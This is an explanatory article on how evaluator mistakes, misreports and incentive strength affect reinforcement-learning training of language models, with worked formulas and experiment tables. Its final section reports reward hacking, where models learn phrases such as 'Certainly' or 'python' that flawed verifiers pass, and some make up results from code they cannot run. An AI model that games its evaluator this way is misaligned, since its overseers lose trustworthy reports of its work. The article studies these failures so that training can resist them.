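# Evaluator misreporting and incentive strength in AI training rewards

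## How does an evaluator's report become an incentive in training?

A large language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge body of text. This gives it fluency and a good deal of knowledge, but no particular tendency to answer questions correctly or helpfully. Developers add that tendency afterwards, and one of their main tools is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, an evaluator scores them, and an update to the model makes high-scoring answers more likely.

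The evaluator is whatever scores the model's answers, such as a person, an answer key, a set of software tests, another language model, or sometimes the model itself. Its report is the score or label it gives. The developer wants to reward the true quality of an answer but usually cannot observe it, and training responds only to the report. Reports can be wrong because evaluators make mistakes, because trained models learn to fool them, or because some evaluators gain by reporting something other than what they see. How much a wrong report matters depends on incentive strength, which is how much a change in the report changes what the model learns to do.

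### One prompt, from answers to update

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) splits a round of training on a single prompt, such as a maths problem, into four steps.

1. The current model writes a group of independent answers to the prompt. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on the model that made this style of training popular, used 16 per question.
2. The evaluator gives each answer *i* a reward $r_i$.
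3. The training code compares each reward with the rest of the group. It subtracts the group's average $\bar r$ and divides by the group's standard deviation $\sigma_r$ (a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero):

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

4. The code changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that answers with a positive $A_i$ become more likely and answers with a negative $A_i$ less likely, each in proportion to the size of $A_i$. With $G$ answers $y_i$ to the prompt $x$ and a learning rate $\eta$, the change is

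$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The quantity $A_i$ is the advantage, or group-relative reward, and the method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Many current training recipes use it or a close variant. Rad and colleagues compare its effect to natural selection, in that types of answer that score above the group's average become more common and those that score below it become rarer. If all the answers in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model never produces a correct answer, the reward has no correct answer to reinforce, however good the evaluator is.

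*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses "incentive" in a purely operational sense, in which a model has an incentive toward a behaviour only when the training signal locally raises the probability of that behaviour. The model doesn't have to want reward or plan how to get it, and step 4 works the same way whether or not the model reasons about reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) points out that GRPO amplifies whatever the evaluator accepts, including bad answers that it wrongly passes (false positives).

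### Where the report comes from

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person called a rater reads two answers to the same prompt and reports which is better. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes how developers turn these picks into a reward. They fit a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, so that the probability of a rater preferring one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. A gap of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the rater picks the higher-scoring answer. Developers then freeze the reward model and use it to score the trained model's answers. Raters therefore never see most of the answers that their picks reward, and a bad habit among raters affects the trained model only to the extent that the reward model has learned it.

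Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces raters at this stage with a verifier, an automatic check of the output. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies of such checks, distinguish answer checkers, which extract the final answer and compare it with a reference, from checkers that run a program against tests or put a proof through a proof assistant. The verifier's report goes straight into step 3, usually as a 1 or a 0. The report can be wrong even though the check is automatic. One audit they cite tested four configurations of widely used maths verifiers on reference answers rewritten in mathematically identical forms, and the configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

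Essays, medical advice and other open-ended tasks have no answer key, so developers can prompt a language model to act as a judge, often with a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria written for each task prompt. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the usual calculation. The judge answers yes or no on each criterion, then code adds up the weights of the criteria that got a yes and divides by the total of the positive weights, so a perfect answer earns 1. For example, suppose three desirable criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, and an undesirable one has a weight of −4. An answer that meets the first and third but also shows the undesirable behaviour earns (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3.

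A model can also grade itself. *RecurSE* (2026) trains a model to judge answers against rubrics. A copy of the current model audits the model's reasoning, and the audit score is the reward. The copy takes on the new weights after each update, so the evaluator changes along with the model.

Real pipelines mix these. The DeepSeek team used rule-based verifiers for maths, code and logic, and kept neural reward models away from those tasks because it had seen models exploit such reward models in large-scale training. For general requests it used reward models, and it built the one for helpfulness from the judgments of an earlier DeepSeek model. That model compared each pair of answers four times, with the order shuffled, and the team kept 66,000 pairs in which one answer scored clearly higher than the other. In that design, a quirk in the earlier model's judgments passes through the reward model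 and then the trained model before it reaches users.

### Principal, agent and supervisor

Economists have for decades studied arrangements in which an agent does work for a principal who cannot see everything the agent does. The standard example is a manager running a firm for its owner. Often the principal also hires a supervisor to watch the agent and report, and the agent's pay depends on the report. In training, the developer is the principal, the trained model is the agent, and the evaluator is the supervisor.

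The supervisor deserves a separate role because it can have its own incentives. Agarwal and colleagues built a small version of the trio, in which a solver writes code, an auditor decides whether to flag it, and a principal assigns a value to each combination of outcomes. The auditor earns reward for catching bad work and loses some for each audit and each false alarm. Harsher penalties for the solver leave less bad work to catch, so auditing earns the auditor less. At the model's equilibrium, the auditing rate equals the solver's gain from misbehaving divided by the gap between the solver's reward for good work and its penalty, so doubling that gap halves the auditing rate.

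The economics of incentives fits the evaluator better than it fits the trained model. A human rater is a paid worker, and Rawat notes that raters may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. The trained model receives no income, and a reward only changes its parameters. Economic results that assume a worker dislikes effort or risky pay therefore need a new argument before anyone applies them to the model.

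### What makes the incentive strong or weak

In a sales contract the strength of the incentive is easy to find, since a 10% commission is twice as strong as a 5% one. The obvious counterpart in training would be the size of the reward. Under GRPO, that lever does nothing. Suppose four answers to a prompt receive scores of 9, 7, 6 and 2 out of 10:

| Answer | Score | Score × 10 | Lenient and compressed: 7 + score/10 | Advantage in all three cases | Compressed score, rounded | Advantage after rounding |
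|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 90 | 7.9 | +1.18 | 8 | +0.58 |
| B | 7 | 70 | 7.7 | +0.39 | 8 | +0.58 |
| C | 6 | 60 | 7.6 | 0 | 8 | +0.58 |
| D | 2 | 20 | 7.2 | −1.57 | 7 | −1.73 |

The original scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2.55. Multiplying them by ten gives an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 25.5, so the factor of ten cancels. *ViRA* (2026) proves this for any positive multiplier and any constant added to the whole group, even when these differ between groups. *SetGRPO* (2026) describes testing the same property on frozen groups of answers and finding no systematic change in the resulting updates. So an evaluator who raises every score by the same amount, or shrinks the range of scores by the same factor, produces the same training signal as a harsher evaluator who uses a wider range.

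Standardising also magnifies tiny differences. If one answer in a group of $N$ scores slightly below the others and the rest tie, *ViRA* shows that its advantage is $-\sqrt{N-1}$, however small the gap. In a group of 16 that is −3.87. Some developers therefore subtract the average but skip the division, so that the size of the reward counts again. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a rare success on a hard question then counts for much less. With the division, the only correct answer among 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, against 1 for each correct answer when half the group is correct. Without it, the figures are 0.94 and 0.5.

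Five other settings do change the strength of the incentive: the weight of the report against other reward terms, the KL penalty, the length of training, the number of candidates, and how finely the evaluator grades. In economic theory, how strong the incentive should be depends partly on how precise the measurement is.

**Weight against other rewards.** Developers often add several rewards together before standardising the sum, which makes the relative scale of each reward matter a great deal. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved that the reward with the most variation inside the group dominates the advantage. For two unrelated rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 5, their formula gives correlations with the advantage of 0.20 and 0.98. They then trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama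 model raised its readability score by avoiding difficult Japanese words, and eventually stopped writing Japanese at all. A separate AI judge preferred its output to the untrained model's only 35.6% of the time, compared with 68.8% when the team standardised each reward before adding them.

A reward's stated weight can be misleading for the same reason. DeepSeek gave accuracy and correct formatting equal weight, but in a group where every answer is wrong, accuracy does not vary and the advantages come entirely from differences in formatting. Wang (2026) reports a severe case in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. Wang trained language-model agents on simulated household tasks and added a small reward for correctly predicting the agent's next observation. Early on, every attempt in most groups failed, so nearly all the variation in reward came from the prediction reward. Coefficients of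 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 on that reward produced advantages of similar size, and all three runs ended with a success rate of 1% or less. The agents had settled into situations that they could predict perfectly. Removing only the division by the standard deviation brought performance back to the baseline.

**The KL penalty.** Most recipes charge the model for moving away from the behaviour of a reference model, usually the one it started from. The name comes from Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Rawat gives the policy that this penalty leads to when optimisation runs to its end. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ the weight of the penalty, then

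$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(y)/\lambda}$$

If two answers are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by one point, the trained model chooses the higher-scored one 73% of the time with $\lambda = 1$, 88% of the time with $\lambda = 0.5$, and practically always with $\lambda = 0.1$.

This formula uses raw rewards, so halving $\lambda$ has the same effect as doubling the reward. GRPO standardises rewards, so a multiplier shifts the balance between reward and KL penalty only if the developer applies it afterwards. *CorrGRPO* (2026) shows by derivation that multiplying the advantages by $c$ multiplies the reward part of the gradient by $c$ and leaves the KL part unchanged. DeepSeek set the KL coefficient to a mild 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version of the trained model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited drift within each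 stretch more than drift over the whole run.

**Length of training.** One update changes the model very little, but repeating the same report over thousands of steps changes it a lot. Rad and colleagues solved a simplified case with a perfect evaluator, in which answers are either good or bad. Their solution depends on the learning rate and the training time only through their product. If half the answers are bad at the start, the bad share falls to 15% when the product reaches 4, to 5% at 8 and to 1.5% at 16. Using a reward for fewer steps therefore weakens the incentive. DeepSeek used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps in its second reinforcement-learning stage, after finding that more steps with them could lead to reward hacking, in which a model collects high scores without doing the intended task.

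**Number of candidates.** An evaluator's report can also influence the model by determining which answers are selected for training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a stage of the DeepSeek pipeline in which an intermediate model generated candidate answers and the developers kept the best for a training set of about 800,000 samples. The evaluator's preferences affect the selected answers more strongly when there are more candidates. Suppose that 1% of answers contain a flaw that the evaluator wrongly scores above everything else. The top-scoring answer then has the flaw 15% of the time with 16 candidates and 47% of the time with 64.

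A pass-or-fail report often gives every attempt in a group the same reward, which leaves no signal to train on. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) describes a training setup for searching documents and answering questions in which only about 6.5% of groups gave a meaningful gradient under a sparse reward. A denser reward fixed this, but retrieval improved at both search depths only when the reward also included a rubric distilled from experts. Finer grading strengthens the incentive, but whether that incentive is useful depends on what the grades measure.

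Rounding also makes compressed scores harmful. In the last two columns of the table, an evaluator who uses only 7s and 8s gives the excellent answer A and the middling answer C the same score.

### Three ways a report can be wrong

In an example from *MetaRubric* (2026), the rubric for a medical question required the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only remarked that guidelines differ across regions, but an AI judge wrongly marked the criterion as met. This one verdict could reflect any of three kinds of error, which have very different consequences for training.

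The judge may have made a random error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines random error as error that is independent of the prompt and the answer once the answer's true correctness is fixed. The model's writing cannot affect the false-positive and false-negative rates, so they stay constant throughout training. Rad and colleagues show that the direction of learning then depends on the sign of Youden's index J, which is one minus the false-positive rate minus the false-negative rate.

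Or the judge may reliably accept a remark about regions in place of a question. That would be an exploitable error, a wrong approval that the model can learn to trigger. Its rate can climb during training, so Egashira and colleagues track both the average verifier reward, which training pushes up, and the average oracle reward, which a perfect checker would have given. One of their deliberately flawed verifiers passed any answer that contained the word "python". A predictable error is not always exploitable, though. If a verifier wrongly rejects a certain format, the model can learn to avoid it, and if an answer key is wrong for particular questions, the model can't choose which questions it gets. Gupta and Joshi use "exploitable" only for false positives whose trigger the model can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

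The remaining possibility is a misreport, in which the evaluator judged the answer correctly but reported something else because it gains by doing so. An answer key cannot misreport, although the people who write it can. Human raters can too, for instance when a generous score spares them an argument with a manager. For an AI judge, "gains" has the same operational meaning as "incentive", so the test is whether its own training rewarded it for the grades it gave. In *RecurSE*, the auditing copy shares its weights with the trained model, but the update runs only through the outputs under audit, not through the audit itself. This closes the most direct route to rewarding lenient self-grading.

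A misreport can also be an exploitable error. If a rater approves long answers unread in order to finish sooner, the rater is misreporting, and the model can learn to write long answers. The effect of a misreport on training also depends on which scores in the group it changes. If the evaluator in the table adds two points to every answer, the advantages stay the same. If the evaluator raises only answer D, from 2 to 7, D's advantage rises from −1.57 to −0.23, and C's falls from 0 to −1.15 even though its score is unchanged. The update then pushes C down the most.

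## What do random evaluator errors do to training?

Random errors weaken the training signal but don't change its direction, provided the evaluator passes good answers more often than bad ones. This holds for pass-or-fail reports whose errors the model cannot cause. Two rates then describe the evaluator completely. The false-positive rate is the share of bad answers it passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of good answers it fails. Subtracting both rates from 1 gives J, so a verifier that passes 10% of bad answers and fails 30% of good ones has a J of 1 − 0.1 − 0.3, or 0.6.

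### Why J scales the signal

Let $r^*$ be the true quality of an answer (1 for good, 0 for bad) and $\tilde r$ the evaluator's report. A good answer passes with probability 1 − FN and a bad one with probability FP. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, write both cases as one straight line:

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \text{FP} + J\,r^*$$

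With the verifier above, a bad answer earns 0.1 on average and a good one earns 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7.

Now take a large group of answers to one prompt, of which a share $s$ is good. The average report in the group is $\text{FP} + J s$. Subtracting it from each answer's expected report gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] - (\text{FP} + J s) = J\,(r^* - s)$$

The false-positive rate cancels out, leaving J times the advantage that a perfect evaluator would have given. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) proved that when the training code subtracts the group average but does not divide by the standard deviation, the average update is exactly J times the update from a perfect evaluator.

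An evaluator with high accuracy can still have a low J. Suppose 90% of the answers to a prompt are good and the evaluator passes everything. It is right 90% of the time, but its false-positive rate is 100%, so its J is 0 and the model learns nothing from it.

### Standardised rewards and the sign of J

Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and random errors change that too. Rad and colleagues show that the average advantage of a good answer then exceeds that of a bad one by

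$$\frac{J}{\sigma}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where $q$ is the share of answers that pass. If half the answers to a prompt are bad, five different evaluators give these results:

| False positives | False negatives | J | Share that passes | Standard deviation | Gap between good and bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.6 | 40% | 0.49 | 1.22 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.4 | 70% | 0.46 | 0.87 |
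| 50% | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 55% | 0.50 | −0.20 |

In this balanced case the gap shrinks almost in proportion to J, but on very hard prompts it shrinks much more. If only one answer in a hundred is good, a perfect evaluator produces a gap of about 10, because standardising magnifies a rare success. The evaluator with J = 0.6 produces a gap of 1.95, a loss of about 80% instead of 40%. Its false positives cause most of the variation in reward, so standardising no longer magnifies the good answer much. The same happens on very easy prompts, where false negatives cause the variation.

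Rad and colleagues put the gap into an equation for how the share of bad answers, $p$, changes during training at learning rate $\eta$:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J alone determines whether the bad share falls or grows. If J is above zero, the bad share falls toward zero, and errors only slow the fall. Rad and colleagues estimate that training with an evaluator at J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. If J is below zero, the bad share grows until the model gives almost no good answers.

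At exactly zero, the model still changes, but not systematically. Each small group still contains some answers that passed and some that failed, so each update pushes the model in some direction. These pushes are random and mostly cancel out, and their size is inversely proportional to the square root of the group size. Rad and colleagues compare them to genetic drift in a small population.

### Experiments with injected errors

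To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, using 10,239 problems with unit tests. They used groups of eight answers, set the KL penalty to zero and flipped the test results at random at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps and measured how often the model solved 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved on first attempt |
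|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory, and the direction clearly changes at zero. The runs are too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up with the clean one, and Rad and colleagues leave that question open.

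The last row fits less well. At the starting accuracy, J = −0.1 gives a gap of only about −0.2, so the model should have got worse more slowly than the J = 0.3 runs got better. Instead, it lost almost all its ability in the same number of steps. Rad and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, so more of them exceed the length limit and get zero from the training code. That adds false negatives and lowers J further.

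Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, giving an average J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when no rewards were flipped. With 50% flipped, where J is zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed with 30% flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as on J.

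It also matters whether errors affect whole groups or individual answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, Plesner and colleagues found that flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. One likely reason is that flipping a whole group of wrong answers leaves them tied, which teaches the model nothing, whereas flipping only one gives that answer a large positive advantage. With a 10% false-positive rate, 57% of all-wrong groups of eight contain at least one wrongly rewarded answer.

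El Mansouri and colleagues report the largest losses. They trained five small models on school and competition mathematics with a KL penalty and a fixed training budget, and final accuracy fell by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The amount of error explains only part of that spread. At the same error rates, 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on the MATH benchmark and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. Gupta and Joshi point out that these runs did not use clipping, a standard cap on how much one update can change the model. Restoring it in a short follow-up run raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so the training setup probably accounts for some of the loss.

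### When a delay becomes a lasting loss

Rad and colleagues predict that noisy training eventually catches up, but this prediction depends on their having switched off the KL penalty. With the penalty on, training stops making progress once the pull of the reward balances the pull back toward the starting model, which happens sooner when the reward signal is weaker.

With a KL penalty of weight $\lambda$ and rewards that are not standardised, training on the evaluator's average report multiplies the odds of a good answer by $e^{J/\lambda}$. If half of a model's answers are good at the start and $\lambda = 0.25$, training with a perfect evaluator raises the share to 98%. With $J = 0.6$ the share reaches 92%, and with $J = 0.4$ it reaches 83%. More training doesn't raise these figures, but a smaller penalty would.

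El Mansouri and colleagues proved that, under GRPO with standardised rewards and any J between 0 and 1, the model's accuracy settles above its starting level but strictly below the level it would reach with a perfect evaluator. Rad and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their equation. They also found that accuracy settles at its starting level when J is zero and below it when J is negative. A KL penalty can therefore stop a misleading evaluator from completely destroying the model's accuracy, but it can't make that evaluator useful.

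In practice, the effect of these errors depends on the size of the penalty. With DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the formula above multiplies the odds by $e^{100}$ even when J = 0.1, so the balance point is practically perfect accuracy. With a penalty that small, a large shortfall would mostly come from running out of training steps. A developer who sees training stall with a noisy evaluator can train for longer or lower the penalty to find out whether the cause is too few steps or the penalty itself.

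### False positives against false negatives

In the runs by Rad and colleagues, two evaluators had the same J of 0.3, but training with the one that made only false negatives produced a better model than training with the one that made only false positives (16.0% against 14.6%). The difference is small and comes from a single pair of settings, but the gap formula predicts it. If the model solves 12.8% of problems and the evaluator fails 70% of good answers, only 4% of answers pass, so the rewards vary little and the gap is 1.56. If the evaluator instead passes 70% of bad answers, 74% of answers pass, so the rewards vary more and the gap is 0.68.

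False positives also lower the quality of the answers that pass. With no false positives, every reinforced answer is good, though the model learns nothing from the many groups with no passing answer. With a 70% false positive rate, only 17% of passing answers are good.

The same formula predicts that false negatives do more harm once the model gets most answers right. At 90% good answers, the gap is 1.76 for the evaluator with only false positives and 0.68 for the one with only false negatives. The long-run analysis by Rad and colleagues is consistent with this. Without false negatives, the share of bad answers eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square of the training time, and with them it falls only in inverse proportion to the training time. Rad and colleagues cite these rates in support of their finding that false positives do more harm, but the rates support the opposite conclusion.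 Most answers were wrong throughout their runs, so the runs don't test the formula's prediction.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in people. In the standard model of a worker who earns a bonus for a good appraisal, effort raises the chance of the bonus by J, from the false-positive rate to one minus the false-negative rate. Effort is therefore worth J times the bonus, and an equal rise in either error rate should reduce effort equally. *Loss Averse Agents and Lenient Supervisors in Performance Appraisal* (Marchegiani, Reggiani and Rizzolli, 2016) tested this in a laboratory. Subjects did a task for piece-rate pay and then said whether they would accept each of three contracts: one with accurate appraisal, one that sometimes failed to reward deserving work, and one that sometimes rewarded undeserving work. The experimenters picked a contract at random, and subjects who had accepted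 it could keep working. Failing to reward deserving work reduced effort significantly more than rewarding undeserving work.

Marchegiani and colleagues explain this by loss aversion. Workers who make an effort expect the bonus, and missing it feels worse than an unearned bonus feels good. GRPO has no such asymmetry. It compares each reward with the group average, and a reward below the average counts exactly as much as one the same distance above it. Advice to supervisors to err on the generous side therefore doesn't carry over to training. For a model that still fails most of its prompts, a strict verifier is the better choice.

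The economic model also includes a cost of effort, which the simple training equation lacks. A worker makes an effort only if J times the bonus exceeds that cost, so an inaccurate appraisal can remove the incentive entirely even when J is positive. For the trained model, any positive J is enough if training runs long enough without a KL penalty. With a penalty, a smaller J produces a smaller improvement.

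### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the two error rates, the straight line at the start of this section can run backwards. Cai and colleagues call this the backward correction:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - \text{FP}}{J}$$

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, the reward for a pass becomes 1.5 and the reward for a fail becomes −0.17. On average, a good answer then earns 1 (0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17) and a bad one earns 0. El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula.

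This correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, so standard GRPO cancels it completely. Cai and colleagues divide the corrected rewards by a fixed or slowly changing scale instead of the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the standard deviation that a perfect evaluator's rewards would have.

Even then, the correction adds no information about which answers are good. Once the code has subtracted the group average, the false-positive rate disappears again and all that remains is a division by J. This strengthens the incentive relative to the KL penalty, and lowering the penalty while raising the learning rate would do the same. It also magnifies the noise. El Mansouri and colleagues injected errors into training on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, using the version of GRPO without the division:

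| J | Qwen3-0.6B, uncorrected | Qwen3-0.6B, corrected | Llama-3.2-1B, uncorrected | Llama-3.2-1B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.3% | – | 65.7% | – |
| 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 60.1% | 70.6% |
| 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% | 53.0% | 68.5% |
| 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 50.2% | 54.7% |
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% | 35.0% | 38.5% |

The correction recovers some accuracy in every row, though not much for Llama at the bottom of the table. At J = 0.1 it multiplies every report by ten, including the wrong ones. In three rows, Llama trained with the correction is more accurate than Llama trained with a perfect evaluator. The average update is the same in both cases, so the advantage comes either from chance or from the extra randomness, which El Mansouri and colleagues think may act as regularisation.

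Chance differences between runs may be large. In a separate test with ordinary GRPO and a real reward model, accuracy was 76.5% with no correction, 72.8% with the formula followed by ordinary standardising, and 79.1% with the adjusted standard deviation. According to El Mansouri and colleagues' algebra, the first two methods are identical, yet their results differed by 3.7 points, so the third method's 2.7-point gain over no correction is hard to interpret.

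In practice, developers have to estimate the error rates. El Mansouri and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training questions, altered half of the correct answers to make wrong ones, and counted a reward model's mistakes. With two off-the-shelf reward models, the correction without the division added between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K. With a third reward model on programming tasks, which passed 53% of wrong answers, it added 1.5 points for one trained model and 0.1 for the other. The estimated J did not predict which maths reward model would train better, since the one with J = 0.59 gave lower uncorrected accuracy than the one with J = 0.46 in all three comparisons. Altered correct answers may be a poor stand-in for the mistakes a model makes by itself.

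Cai and colleagues also designed a forward correction, which needs only the false-negative rate. An answer that passes gets a weight equal to that rate, and an answer that fails gets that rate minus one. With 30% false negatives, the weights are 0.3 and −0.7. On average, good answers get a weight of zero and bad answers get −J, so the update works by making bad answers less likely. Since the formula never divides by J, a small J doesn't amplify the noise, and a wrong estimate of the false-negative rate does less damage than in the backward correction.

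To estimate the false-negative rate during training, they used a rule-based maths checker as the main evaluator and had a small language model recheck a random 10% of the answers the checker rejected. Across four models, correcting for the estimated rate raised the average score on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over training on the checker alone. Part of that gain may come from the rechecks themselves, which also accepted some correct answers the checker had rejected, but rechecking without the correction beat the checker alone for only one of the four models.

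The corrections helped much more with injected errors. In one test the verifier wrongly failed 5% of good answers in some formats and 45% in others, and wrongly passed 20% of bad ones. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training, 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. J was at least 0.35 in every format, so the simple theory predicts that even uncorrected training would improve the model, but it made the model worse. Uncorrected noise also damaged abilities the training didn't target. Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of grade-school science questions fell from 73.9% to 43.9%, while both corrections kept it at about 74%.

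Neither correction can fix a reward that ranks wrong answers above correct ones, because dividing by a positive J or shifting every reward by the same amount leaves the order of the answers unchanged. Suppose the answer key for one question is wrong and matches the mistake the model usually makes. The verifier passes that mistake and fails the correct answer, so J is negative for that question, whatever its average over the dataset. A wrong key that the model never matches does less harm, because every answer fails and the group provides no training signal.

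Gupta and Joshi report that Zhu and Kang tested the harmful case by replacing correct answer keys with a model's own wrong answers. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The forward correction failed even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rates, and only rechecking the keys helped. Gupta and Joshi also found no test of either correction against false positives that the model can learn to trigger.

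## What happens when the model can trigger the evaluator's errors?

An error that the model can trigger may be very rare at the start of training and still become dominant. The error favours the same type of bad answer every time, so training makes that type more common. Random errors don't do this because they affect all bad answers alike.

Suppose the model writes four answers to a prompt. Answer A is correct. Answer B is wrong but contains a phrase that the evaluator always passes. Answers C and D are wrong and fail. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so A and B get an advantage of +1, and C and D get −1. The update reinforces the phrase as strongly as the correct answer. If B had passed through a random error, similar answers would mostly fail on later prompts, and the effect would average out. But the phrase gets the same reinforcement every time, and it works on every prompt, whereas learning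 to solve one problem helps only partly with the next.

The error rate also changes as the model changes. Suppose the evaluator never rejects a correct answer. If 20 of 100 answers are correct and one of the 80 wrong ones contains the phrase, the false-positive rate is 1.25% and J is about 0.99. If, later in training, 60 answers are correct, 30 are wrong with the phrase and 10 are wrong without it, the false-positive rate is 75% and J is 0.25, although the evaluator has not changed.

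The reward corrections from Cai and colleagues can't help here, because they rely on error rates that don't depend on the answer's content, and A and B receive identical reports.

### Plateau and collapse on a controlled task

Egashira and colleagues studied exploitable errors on sums of three to six decimal numbers, where code can check every answer exactly. They trained two small open models for 500 steps with DAPO, a close variant of GRPO, and built a different flaw into the verifier for each run. They then tested the models on 500 new problems:

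| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B, solved on first attempt | OLMo3-7B, solved on first attempt |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails correct answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
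| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the evaluator passed half of all wrong answers at random, Qwen's final accuracy was 3.4 points lower. When it instead passed wrong answers containing a particular word, Qwen lost 21 points with "Certainly" and nearly all its accuracy with "python". With "Certainly", the model learned to open with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Once almost every answer passed, the rewards stopped varying and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. With "python", the model learned to write code that it couldn't run and make up the result. They call this a collapse because accuracy falls during training.

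To predict which of these will happen, they defined the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$. It is the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from a perfect checker:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A^*$ is the advantage computed from true correctness. A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average. They then trained OLMo about 60 times, each time with a verifier that passed a different three-word phrase. They describe four of these runs in detail:

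| Share of answers with the phrase before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt instead of answering |
| 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To answer correctly without the phrase |
| 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% | To work the phrase into correct solutions |
| 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% | To work the phrase into correct solutions |

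A common phrase that tends to appear with bad answers leads to collapse. A phrase that tends to appear with good answers leads to a plateau even when it is rarer, because training on correct answers also spreads the phrase. A rarer phrase that tends to appear with bad answers fades out. In Gupta and Joshi's formula, the harm follows the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula, and their four examples don't fit this one. The product for the second phrase has the same sign as the product for the first and is about half as large, yet the second phrase did almost no harm.

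The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" made wrong answers pass only half the time, the models stopped exploiting it and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect verifier. At 80%, Qwen's accuracy fell, then began to recover after about step 100. A simple explanation for the 50% result is that a wrong answer with the trigger earns an average reward of 0.5, while an ordinary attempt earns an average equal to the model's true success rate. Ordinary attempts therefore earn more once the model solves more than half of its problems. Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the result to a conditional advantage that is too low, but that quantity depends on true correctness, so it doesn't change when the verifier becomes less reliable.

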